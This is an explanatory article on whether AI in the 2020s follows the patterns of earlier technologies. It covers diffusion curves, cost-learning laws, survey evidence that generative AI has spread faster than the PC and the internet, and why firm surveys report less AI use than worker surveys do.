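# Does AI in the 2020s follow or break the patterns of past technologies?

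## What patterns did earlier technologies follow, and what would count as breaking them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that otherwise need human thought. Research on it goes back decades, but most public use dates from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text). Systems that produce prose, computer code or images on request are called generative AI. To predict how these systems will affect prices, jobs and economic growth, forecasters often start from the record of older technologies, especially steam power, electricity, the computer and the internet.

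Economists have measured four patterns that recur across earlier technologies. The use of a new technology tends to climb along an S-shaped curve. Its unit cost falls as producers make more of it. Its effect on productivity, meaning output per hour worked, arrives long after the invention. Its growth eventually meets physical or institutional limits. Some researchers, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to be a "normal technology" that roughly follows these patterns, while others point to properties of AI that steam engines and computers did not have. The disagreement is hard to settle without stating each pattern exactly and specifying which measurements would contradict it.

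### General-purpose technologies and the usual comparisons

A general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. This definition comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, applied these criteria to electricity and information technology. They note that most technologies meet each criterion to some extent, so general-purpose technologies differ from others only in degree. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, expand the list to six traits. One addition is the lack of close substitutes, which rules out the felt-tipped pen, a sceptical historian's example of a product with many uses but little economic importance.

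Whether a technology is general-purpose matters for forecasts because it affects how long the technology keeps raising productivity growth. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast general-purpose technologies with the light bulb. Electric lighting raised productivity growth while it spread, but once the market was full, output per hour stayed higher and no longer grew faster. A general-purpose technology raises growth for longer because it keeps leading to new products and new ways of organising work.

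Nobody has a reliable test for whether a technology is general-purpose. Petralia (2018) reports that Moser and Nicholas, using patents of publicly traded companies from the 1920s, rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology. A test that excludes electricity would tell us little about whether AI qualifies. It is also hard to date when a technology becomes general-purpose. Bekar and colleagues judge that the electronic computer clearly was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no identifiable moment of change.

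The standard set of comparison technologies is small. Crafts's *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* compares steam in Britain from 1780 to 1860, electricity in the United States from 1899 to 1929, and American information and communications technology from 1974 to 2000. Researchers usually treat the internet as part of that last case or as a separate one. Start dates are partly a choice. Jovanovic and Rousseau begin each era when the technology reaches 1% diffusion in the median industry, which gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. But Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in 1882, and a mainframe computer predicted the winner of the 1952 US presidential election. Dating AI from ChatGPT and electricity from Pearl Street will make AI look faster than if the same rule dated both.

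Historians also chose all these cases because they succeeded. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the traits of a general-purpose technology, as Bekar and colleagues observe, but engineers could not make them efficient enough to spread, and they rarely appear in comparisons with AI. Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, show how this kind of selection distorts estimates. They tracked 662,868 words that were new to the *New York Times* after 1990, of which only about 3% ever drew ten or more mentions in a year. When they restricted the sample to words that had once been popular, they overestimated how far a rise in popularity leads to further rises. In simulations, the selected sample showed momentum even where they had built none in. The same statistical problem applies to technologies. Someone who knows only electricity and the internet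 will overestimate how well fast early growth predicts eventual dominance. Selection can also bias the comparison the other way, since AI may look ordinary beside the handful of most successful technologies in history when it would stand out among inventions in general.

### How technologies spread

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of people, firms or countries. The share of the population that has adopted it often follows a logistic curve, which grows almost exponentially at first and then slows towards a ceiling:

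L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + r·t)))

L(t) is the share that has adopted by time t, and K is the ceiling, the share that eventually adopts. The parameter r sets the speed of adoption, and a and r together set its timing. Adoption grows fastest at t = −a/r, when it reaches half the ceiling. It takes about 4/r years to rise from 12% to 88% of the ceiling.

The classic application is hybrid corn, a cross-bred seed that American farmers took up from the 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to each state and crop-reporting district, so that the differences between places came down to three numbers. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, then explained each of the three by profit:

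- The starting date depended on seed producers, who had to breed separate hybrids for each locality and went first to the large markets. Parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn acreage under hybrids by 1936, parts of Alabama only after 1948.
- The speed depended on what farmers stood to gain. Hybrids yielded some 15 to 20% more almost everywhere, which meant more extra bushels on good land than on poor land.
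- The ceiling was close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt but only 30 to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where many farmers risked losing money on the seed.

Well before the midpoint, the formula reduces to roughly K·e^(a + r·t), where a high ceiling with a late start is indistinguishable from a low ceiling with an early one. Researchers can therefore estimate the growth rate from early data, but not the ceiling. A few years of steep growth in AI use are compatible with saturation at a third of all workers or at nearly all of them.

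Counting adopters also leaves out intensity of use, which is how much each adopter uses a technology. A firm in which one employee has a computer counts the same as a firm in which everyone does. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, report a test on measures that include intensity, such as card payments per person instead of the share of people who hold a card. The S-shaped logistic curve fitted badly in 53% of 3,921 combinations of a technology and a country, most often because the ceiling kept rising, as it did for cars and personal computers. So a departure from an S-curve would not by itself set AI apart from earlier technologies.

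New technologies have also been spreading faster for a long time. *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter from the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization, cites a study of 31 electrical household products introduced in the United States between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the century, a product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation, and by the 1980s that time had roughly halved. Later inventions have also tended to reach other countries sooner. A technology of the 2020s would therefore break the pattern if it spread only as fast as the refrigerator did.

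### How costs fall

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant proportion each time the total number built doubled. The relation now bears the name Wright's law:

c = c0·Q^(−b)

Here c is the cost of one unit, Q is cumulative production (everything made so far), c0 is the cost when Q equals one, and b measures how strongly cost responds to Q. Each doubling of Q multiplies unit cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). For rocket launches, *From Sputnik to Starship* gives a b of 0.34, meaning that a 1% increase in the cumulative payload sent to space went with a 0.34% fall in the cost per kilogram. This is a learning rate of about 21%.

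Moore's law began as an observation about the number of components on a computer chip. Economists have generalized it to the claim that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time, c = c0·e^(−m·t), whatever the volume of production. If production stopped, costs would keep falling under Moore's law but stop falling under Wright's law, which suggests that they fall because people learn by making things.

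Data on past technologies seldom show whether costs fall with cumulative production (Wright's law) or exponentially with time (Moore's law). *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both laws on 62 technologies, using data up to a past date to forecast later costs that were already known. Wright's law did slightly better. The results were close because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If production grows exponentially at rate g, an exponential fall in cost at rate m is the same as Wright's law with exponent b = m/g. The two laws give different forecasts when production suddenly speeds up, as it has for AI. Wright's law then implies that costs will fall faster per year even though each doubling of cumulative production still cuts them by the same percentage, so a record annual price drop need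 not mean that the technology is unusual.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, caution that causation can also run from price to production, because cheaper products sell in larger numbers. They also give a formula for forecast error under Moore's law. If the logarithm of cost is forecast τ years ahead from m years of data, the expected squared error is proportional to τ + τ²/m. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in estimating the trend. With five years of data, the two terms are equal for a five-year forecast, and the second is twice the first for a ten-year forecast. Price series for generative AI are only a few years long, so in most extrapolations of them to the 2030s, error in the trend contributes at least as much as future shocks.

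Computing became cheaper faster than anything else in these data, but the prices of beer and aluminium fell along curves of the same form. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) describes 53 technologies with one statistical model in which the rate differs by technology. It is less clear what counts as a unit. A transistor on a modern chip is a different product from one sold singly in the 1960s, and a page of text from one generation of language model is a different product from a page from the next. Comparisons of AI prices therefore need to hold performance fixed.

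### Late productivity gains and limits to growth

Steam is the example with the longest delay between invention and economic effect. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, estimates that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and that its effect peaked about a hundred years after James Watt's engine, once high-pressure steam arrived in the second half of the nineteenth century. Electric motors and computers also took decades to show up in productivity figures. The usual explanation is that a general-purpose technology needs complementary investments, such as new factory layouts, new skills and better versions of the technology, which take longer than buying the machine.

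This pattern is less regular than the S-shaped spread of use and the steady fall in cost. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares electricity use in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and finds no general productivity boost from electrification; the gains varied widely between countries. Bekar and colleagues point out that only the early theories of general-purpose technologies made a slowdown followed by a surge inevitable. Weak productivity figures a few years after ChatGPT are therefore what the record would lead us to expect, but we would also see them if AI turned out to be a minor technology.

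Some limits on a technology's growth are physical. The number of components on a chip doubled every year at first and later every two years, and *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* connects such slowdowns to S-curves in performance, in which growth falls off as a technology matures. Other limits come from infrastructure. According to WIPO, electric cars have spread more slowly than other recent inventions because they need charging stations and grid capacity. WIPO also lists institutional obstacles and resistance to change among the reasons why better technologies can spread slowly. When one version of a technology reaches its limit, progress may continue because a successor starts a new curve on top of the old one, so the date of a slowdown is much harder to predict than the fact that one will come.

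### Why AI might depart from the record

A pattern-breaking mechanism is a proposed reason why AI would depart from the patterns of earlier technologies. To be testable, it needs a signature, which is a measurement that would be expected if the mechanism is at work but unlikely if AI follows the historical pattern. The table lists the main proposed mechanisms.

| Proposed mechanism | What the record would suggest | Signature |
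|---|---|---|
| Delivery over devices people already own | Use spreads from place to place as suppliers build infrastructure | Wide use within months of release, in rich and poor countries at almost the same time |
| AI speeding up its own development | Improvement at a steady or falling rate | A rate of improvement that itself rises, without a matching rise in researchers, spending or hardware |
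| Automated invention | New instruments help researchers, who still do the inventing | Discoveries in many fields with little human direction, growing faster than the research workforce |
| Substitution for labour across many tasks at once | Machines take over one task and raise demand for neighbouring ones | Jobs or pay falling together in many exposed occupations, with no offsetting demand elsewhere |
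| Growth that outruns physical limits | Growth slows as inputs run short | Growth that continues at full pace after supplies of power, chips and buildings have tightened |

Generative AI reached users through phones, computers and an internet that were already there. This is the weakest candidate for a real break from past patterns because it has the best-documented precedents. Radio and television sets had a similar advantage where broadcast networks existed. Existing devices also mainly make it easier to start using AI, which does not imply that people will use it for a large part of their work.

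Self-acceleration requires more than a technology that helps to improve itself, which is nothing new. Engineers use computers to design the chips for the next computers, an example that Bekar and colleagues give of how general-purpose technologies normally evolve. Whether progress accelerates itself depends on how strong this feedback is. Suppose that capability A improves according to dA/dt = k·A^p. The percentage growth rate declines if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1 (exponential growth), and rises with each advance only if p is above 1. Chip density doubled more slowly over time despite having a feedback loop. A surge of money and hardware can make AI look self-accelerating, because it would speed up progress even without feedback. An arbitrary scale can also mislead, because a benchmark score can look exponential or flat depending on how its designers space the points. Measures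 in natural units, such as hours of human work or dollars, are safer.

Some earlier inventions made inventing easier. Baily and colleagues use the microscope in their subtitle to represent this class, and Griliches described hybrid corn as a method for developing superior strains, which breeders then had to apply in one locality after another. In both cases people supplied the questions and carried out the work. If AI systems take over those steps, the number of researchers will no longer limit the number of discoveries. More papers or patents would not establish that this had happened, because better instruments and easier writing also increase their number.

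Past technologies have both helped and harmed workers, as the textile industry shows. The spinning jenny of the 1760s made yarn cheaper, and the resulting demand for cloth raised weavers' wages, as an IMF (2025) essay recounts. Later the power loom mechanised weaving too, and hand-loom weavers in Manchester were left working 18-hour days for collapsing pay. AI could therefore do severe harm to one trade without breaking the historical pattern. The argument that AI is different is that it could affect many occupations at once. If it improves at most office tasks together, displaced workers may find that neighbouring jobs are also exposed, meaning that AI can do or speed up many of their tasks, and that those jobs are shrinking as well.

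Growth past physical limits would be the most radical break from earlier patterns, but it is easy to misidentify. If investors rapidly built power stations and chip factories, they would be raising the limits, as railway and electricity companies did. More efficient software can also stretch a fixed supply of chips for a while. Growth would count as this kind of break only if it held up after inputs had become scarce and the easy efficiency gains were gone.

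### Four possible verdicts

Any measurement of AI can be placed in one of four categories by comparing it with the historical record. It is inside the historical range if earlier technologies, measured in the same way and from a comparable starting point, show similar values. It is faster on the same kind of curve if the curve has a familiar form but a parameter outside the historical range, such as a logistic curve with a larger growth rate r or a cost curve with a higher learning rate. It is different in kind if the curve has a new form, or if AI does something that the earlier pattern makes unlikely at any speed, such as making discoveries without human researchers. It is not yet observable if the series is too short or the outcome lies in the future.

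Speed alone cannot move a measurement from the second verdict to the third. A logistic curve with twice the slope is still a logistic curve, and it still has a ceiling. Because diffusion has been accelerating for a century, the newest technology should often be the fastest yet. Electricity and information technology also differed enormously in speed, but they are still comparable. According to Jovanovic and Rousseau, the price of information technology fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had. The computer would have seemed unprecedented to someone who looked only at prices in 1990. Yet information technology spread more slowly through American industry than electricity had, and Jovanovic and Rousseau still concluded that the same force was at work in both eras.

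People and institutions adjust at their own pace, so a change that takes five years can do harm that the same change spread over fifty would not, whatever the shape of the curve. Policymakers therefore have good reason to take even a faster version of a familiar curve seriously. The distinction between a faster curve and a new kind of curve still matters for forecasting, because only the familiar kind gives forecasters reason to expect an eventual slowdown.

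The fourth verdict will be common, and it does not mean "no". An economist who applied this test to steam in 1800, about three decades after Watt's patent, would have found almost no effect in the growth figures and would have been wrong to conclude that none was coming.

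## Have people taken up generative AI faster than the computer and the internet?

The closest comparison comes from surveys that asked Americans nearly the same questions about computers, the internet and generative AI. In 1984 the US government added questions about computers to the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, and in 2001 it added one about the internet. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) reused this design in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. Their Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64, follows the structure of the official one. In 1984 interviewers asked workers, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" In August and November 2024 the online survey asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and, separately, whether people used it outside their job. More than 10,000 people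 took part.

People who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than most. Bick and colleagues therefore compared their results with a Pew Research Center survey that sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024, compared with 29% in Bick and colleagues' survey some months later, so the bias is probably small.

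To compare technologies of different ages, the researchers count the years since each one's first mass-market product. They chose the starting dates partly by asking ChatGPT. They date the personal computer (PC) from the IBM PC of August 1981, and generative AI from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For the internet they use April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation retired its own network and let the internet carry commercial traffic.

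In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 39.4% of adults used generative AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, part of the US central bank, published this first result. The St. Louis Fed (2024) reports that the internet reached about 20% of people two years after its launch, and the PC after three. The internet took about five years to approach 40%, and the PC about twelve.

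Nearly all of AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work. In the working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, 34% of adults used generative AI outside their jobs in late 2024, compared with 5% who used a computer at home in 1984. At work, the shares were 27% for AI after two years and 25% for computers after three, and the working paper concluded that AI had spread through workplaces as fast as the PC. The version published in *Management Science* in 2026 concludes that AI spread faster, and puts its overall use in late 2024 at 45%.

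The higher figures correct for the order of the survey questions. The original survey first asked whether people had heard of generative AI, and ended the questions there for anyone who said no. In August 2025 Bick and colleagues randomly gave half of their respondents a version that asked about use first. In that half, 88.4% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 79.6% in the other, perhaps because some people guessed that a "no" would shorten the survey. Among those who had heard of it, the share of users was similar in both halves. The old order had therefore missed some users, so they raised their 2024 estimates by 5 to 6 percentage points. Such details could change the conclusion about use at work, where the comparison is close, but not the finding that generative AI leads in overall use.

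By May 2026, 61.8% of adults were using generative AI, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), a quarterly series by the same economists. Their companion series show that 45.2% used it for work (*Adoption Rate for Work*) and 54.8% used it outside work (*Adoption Rate Outside of Work*). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work tasks in February 2026, while a Gallup poll from the same month, reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026), found that half of employees used AI at work. All these figures are for the United States, and *Mind the Gap*, by Bick, Blandin and colleagues, reports large differences between the United States and Europe.

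### How the starting year changes the result

Both the PC and generative AI existed before their first mass-market products. The Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80 all went on sale in 1977, four years before the IBM PC. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model used mainly by software developers, in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The table shows how the choice of start date affects the comparison of workplace use. For each start date, it divides the share of workers using the technology by the number of years since that date. The shares are 32% for generative AI in 2024 (the average of the two corrected survey rounds) and 25% for computers in 1984.

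| Starting dates | Generative AI, points per year | PC, points per year | AI's speed relative to the PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2022) and IBM PC (1981) | 16 | 8 | About twice as fast |
| GPT-3 (2020) and IBM PC (1981) | 8 | 8 | About the same |
| ChatGPT (2022) and 1977 machines | 16 | 4 | More than four times as fast |
| GPT-3 (2020) and 1977 machines | 8 | 4 | About twice as fast |

Depending on the start dates chosen, AI can look ordinary (second row) or unprecedented (third row). The first and last rows use comparable starting points for the two technologies, either a mass-market product or an earlier version with a narrower audience, and in both, AI spread through workplaces about twice as fast. The choice of dates matters less for overall use. Even counted from GPT-3, generative AI took about four years to reach 40% of adults, about a year less than the internet and eight years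 less than the PC.

New technologies have spread faster over time. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, accounts for this by extending the trend in earlier household technologies to 2022. On that trend, a new technology would take about 8 years to reach 10% of Americans and 12 years to reach half. Generative AI passed 50% in surveys by Bick and colleagues in spring 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. It would still be well ahead of the trend if counted from GPT-3's release in 2020.

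This comparison probably overstates how unusual AI is. Most of the technologies behind the trend were appliances that households had to buy. Epoch AI also had to leave out the internet, the technology that most resembles AI in how it reaches people, because its data stopped in 2005, before the internet had reached 70% of households.

### How heavily people use it

These figures can count someone who uses a chatbot once a month as a user. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), nearly 90% of American users use generative AI every week, but only a quarter, or about 15% of adults, use it every day. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, found somewhat higher daily use: the share using AI daily for personal activities rose from 14% in April 2025 to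 21% in November. Surveys differ on whether frequent use has grown since then. In Edison Research at SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026), weekly use rose from 52% of adults in February 2026 to 65% in May, as PPC Land (2026) reported. But Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* describes frequent use as flat since November 2025 among people who know the tools.

Bick and colleagues also estimate the share of all work hours in which people use generative AI, which requires some guesswork. A person who works 40 hours over five days might report using AI on several of those days but not all, for 15 to 60 minutes a day. That could mean as little as two days of 15 minutes, or 1.3% of the week's work hours, or as much as four days of an hour, or 10%. Their series *Work Hours Assisted* (2026) uses the midpoint of this range. The estimate for all workers rose from 4.1% in late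 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog.

Users in the survey also estimated how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) puts the average saving across all workers, including those who never use AI, at 1.4% of work hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, or a little over 50 minutes in a 40-hour week. These figures don't measure productivity, because they rest on people's own guesses and workers may take the saved time as a break.

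These series suggest that almost all of the growth in assisted hours came from additional users, although the FRED Blog concludes from them that existing users are using AI more heavily. The share of workers who had used AI in the previous week rose from 26% in November 2024 to 39% in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing the assisted hours by these shares gives about 16% of a weekly user's work time at both dates, and the time saved stays between 5% and 6%. Experienced users may still have increased their use while newcomers who use AI less held the average down. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) offers some support for this, since workers with at least six months' experience use AI for more of their tasks.

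The same study surveyed nearly 14,000 workers about which of their main tasks they did with AI, and describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them, and that share doesn't exceed 70% for any task. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, different people use it for different parts of the job.

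### Is a free website comparable with a computer?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who proposed the "normal technology" view of AI, reject the claim that it is spreading at unprecedented speed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its effects depend on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Their example is "thinking" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Almost a year after ChatGPT introduced them, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

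Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise a widely shared chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, much sooner than Instagram or Netflix did. Social networks grow slowly at first because they are of little use until other people join, and Netflix started with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. Threads, a social network launched through Instagram, grew at least as fast as ChatGPT and then faded. Narayanan and Kapoor think the chart mostly reflects curious early users, and note that ChatGPT had only about 200 million users a year later. Epoch AI, relying on press reports, gives an even lower figure of 110 million for January 2024. But its count then rises to 350 million in December 2024 and 500 million in April 2025, which is more than curiosity can easily explain. Paying subscribers grew more slowly, from 6 million in January 2024 to 20 million in April 2025, when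 about 4% of users paid.

Their argument about cost matters more for the historical comparison. People who went online in the 1990s usually had to buy an expensive computer and pay for a slow connection, and many had already practised at work or at a friend's house. People can open a chatbot without spending money or practising first, so the 20% of Americans who used a PC in 1984 may have been more committed to PCs than the 40% who used generative AI in 2024 were to AI.

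The survey results fit this explanation. AI's lead over the PC was very large at home, where people had to buy the computer themselves, and small at work, where the employer normally paid. Bick and colleagues accept that similar adoption at work does not imply similar benefits. Much of the use at work is informal. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) finds that 41% of workers used generative AI in late 2025, but only about 18% of firms had adopted AI.

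Still, low cost is a feature of the technology, and people who use AI because it is free count as users. In *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, Deming told the Harvard Gazette that AI spread quickly because computers and the internet were already in place for it to build on. Easy access can also turn light use into heavier use. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use of OpenAI's thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing between ordinary and thinking models automatically. A forecast of how many people AI will reach should therefore include the effect of cheap access, but an estimate of AI's value based on its popularity should adjust for it.

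### A faster curve or a different one?

The logistic formula makes it possible to separate how fast a technology is spreading from how far it has already got. If everyone eventually adopts, two readings L1 and L2, taken at times t1 and t2, are enough to calculate the growth rate r:

r = [ln(L2 / (1 − L2)) − ln(L1 / (1 − L1))] / (t2 − t1)

PC use rose from 20% in its third year to 70% in its twenty-second, a logistic growth rate (r) of 0.12 per year. Internet use rose from 20% in its second year to 60% in its seventh, an r of 0.36. Generative AI use rose from 44.6% in August 2024 to 61.8% in May 2026, an r of 0.40. Since 2024, AI has therefore spread more than three times as fast as the PC did, but only about a tenth faster than the internet. This comparison depends on how many adults will eventually use generative AI, which nobody knows yet. If only 80% ever do, its r has been 0.57.

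Most of AI's lead over the internet must therefore date from its first two years. Extending the curve backwards at a rate of 0.40 would put 29% of adults already using generative AI on the day ChatGPT came out. Very few were, so uptake must have been much faster in those early years than it has been since. We would expect this pattern if free delivery over existing devices removed the early stage of diffusion, when people wait for prices to fall and connections to arrive, but did little to speed up the later stage, when they work out what the technology is good for. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that instant deployment "probably made diffusion slightly faster", which fits the period since 2024 but understates the speed-up in the first two years.

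Overall use of generative AI has thus grown faster than use of the computer and the internet did, but along the same kind of curve. Its sudden start and slower climb don't fit a logistic curve cleanly, but neither did more than half of the historical cases that Comin and Mestieri examined. The early users are also similar. In 2024, as in 1984, workers with a university degree were about twice as likely as others to use the new technology at work, and the occupations that had taken up computers early tended to take up AI early. The main exception is that women led in using computers, because so many of them worked as secretaries, while men have led in using AI.

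Intensity of use is harder to compare, because the 1984 survey did not record how often people used their computers. In 2026, weekly users of AI use it for roughly six hours of a 40-hour week, but the survey cannot show whether that is light use by the standards of the early PC.

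## Why do firms report less AI use than workers do?

At the end of 2025, the share of American workers using generative AI on the job was more than twice the share of firms that reported using any AI. In other surveys from the same months, a far higher share of firms reported using it. The discrepancy matters because the large gains from electricity and computers came after firms had reorganised around them, and employees with a chatbot cannot reorganise a firm on their own.

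### The Census series and its break

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the most detailed running record of AI use in American firms. Each year the Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses and contacts a sixth of them every two weeks (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10% in the winter of 2025–26. The bureau weights the answers to correct for differences in response by state, industry and size, but it cannot correct for firms that use AI being more or less willing to reply than similar firms that don't use it.

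In September 2023 the bureau began asking whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7% said yes at first and about 10% did by late 2025. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two straight lines to the series and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024, though Poleg let the data pick the turning point and treats it as exploratory. A year later, a widely read chart from the investment firm Apollo appeared to show AI use falling among the largest companies.

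On 17 November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau broadened its question to AI use "in any of its business functions", so a builder who drafts emails with a chatbot could now answer yes. The share of firms reporting AI use jumped to between 17% and 18%. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it at 19.8% for the period ending 3 May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 24.6% for early October. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated averages from the bureau's files that are consistent with that figure, ranging from 21.1% for firms with five to nine employees to 40.7% for those with 250 or more.

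Almost all of the jump in November 2025 came from the new wording. The bureau used the same annual sample before and after the change, so a change in which firms were surveyed cannot explain it. A government shutdown had stopped the survey for six weeks, but at the earlier pace of 4.4 points a year, the rate would have risen only about half a point in that time. There is also no reliable way to rescale the old figures. Allen calculates that the measured rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, so a single conversion factor would be wrong for most industries. It would probably also be wrong for 2023, when firms had spent less time trying AI for office work.

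Joining the two series would make adoption look faster than it was. If every firm eventually adopts, each series on its own implies a logistic growth rate r of about 0.5 per year, but going from 3.7% in 2023 in the old series to 24.6% in 2026 in the new one implies 0.7.

Two further changes make the latest figures harder to interpret. The bureau replaces its whole sample every summer, most recently after 26 July 2026, which may account for part of the rise since May. Willison reports that since 19 October 2026, to comply with an executive order, the bureau has asked firms about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The early October figure is therefore the last one collected under the old name.

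### How one economy can yield seven figures

Suppose an economy has 10,000 workers in 1,000 firms: 950 small firms with 4 workers each, 40 medium firms with 50 each and 10 large firms with 420 each. Employment in the real American economy is even more concentrated in large firms. By Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of the workforce. In this example, some firms have officially adopted AI, and in many others some employees use it without telling anyone. Where anyone uses AI, half of the staff do.

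| What a researcher asks | Who counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the firm use AI to produce goods or services? | 80 small, 7 medium and 3 large firms | 9% of firms |
| Does the firm use AI in any business function? | 162 small, 14 medium and 4 large firms | 18% of firms |
| How many workers are in firms that use AI in any function? | 648 in small, 700 in medium and 1,680 in large firms | 30% of workers |
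| Does anyone at the firm use AI for work, officially or not? | 450 small, 36 medium and 10 large firms | 50% of firms |
| How many workers are in firms where anyone uses AI? | 1,800 in small, 1,800 in medium and 4,200 in large firms | 78% of workers |
| How many workers use AI themselves? | Half the staff wherever anyone uses it | 39% of workers |
| Does anyone use AI, if small firms are left out? | 46 of the 50 medium and large firms | 92% of firms |

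All seven answers are correct and describe the same economy. The fourth and fifth rows assume that whoever answers for the firm knows how its staff use AI. If unofficial use stays hidden, the results of a survey of firms will fall towards 18% and 30%, while a survey of workers will still give 39%.

### Reconciling the published figures

Firm size accounts for a modest part of the real disagreement. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Size mattered more in 2018, when the same weighting more than tripled the rate. *AI Adoption in America*, by McElheran, Li and colleagues, used a survey of 850,000 American firms from that year and found that fewer than 6% used any of five AI-related technologies, such as machine vision, but that the employment-weighted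 figure was just over 18%. The survey questions differ, but we would expect size to matter less once small firms could use AI through a website instead of building it themselves.

The executive survey is harder to reconcile with the Census. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) worked with central banks to survey senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of the firms used AI. The US figure, weighted by employment, is 78%, compared with 18% in the Census. Weighting the Census figure closes 14 of those 60 points. This suggests that the mix of large and small firms explains less of the gap than Allen thought likely in April 2026, a few weeks before the bureau published the weighted figure.

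British data lead to the same conclusion. Yotzov and colleagues found that 71% of British firms used AI. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of firms with ten or more employees used it in June 2026, as did 49% of those with 250 or more. Weighting the ONS results by firm size could not raise the figure to 71%, because even the largest firms fall well short of that.

Most of the difference must therefore come from who answers and how they interpret the question. The Census asks about the previous two weeks, and Allen suggests that its respondents may still have substantial use in mind after the rewording. About one in ten respondents say they do not know. Senior executives have a wider view of their firms, but they may also feel pressure to say they are keeping up with AI. None of these surveys can show how large each effect is.

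Unofficial use by staff adds to the undercount. The Census also asked firms whether their employees had used AI for any work task in the previous six months. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the NC Department of Commerce, explains that this question covers tools such as ChatGPT even where the firm has no AI initiative. About 23% of firms, employing 41% of workers, said yes. In November 2025, about 41% of workers said they used generative AI on the job. Both figures could be accurate only if every employee used AI in the firms that said yes and nobody did in the others. The worker survey includes government employees, whom the Census leaves out, but they would have to use AI far more than other workers to reconcile the figures. Many firms' respondents must have overlooked their colleagues' use or thought it too minor to mention. Allen doubts that hidden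 use still matters much, since executives report such high rates, but that reasoning applies more to the executive survey than to the Census.

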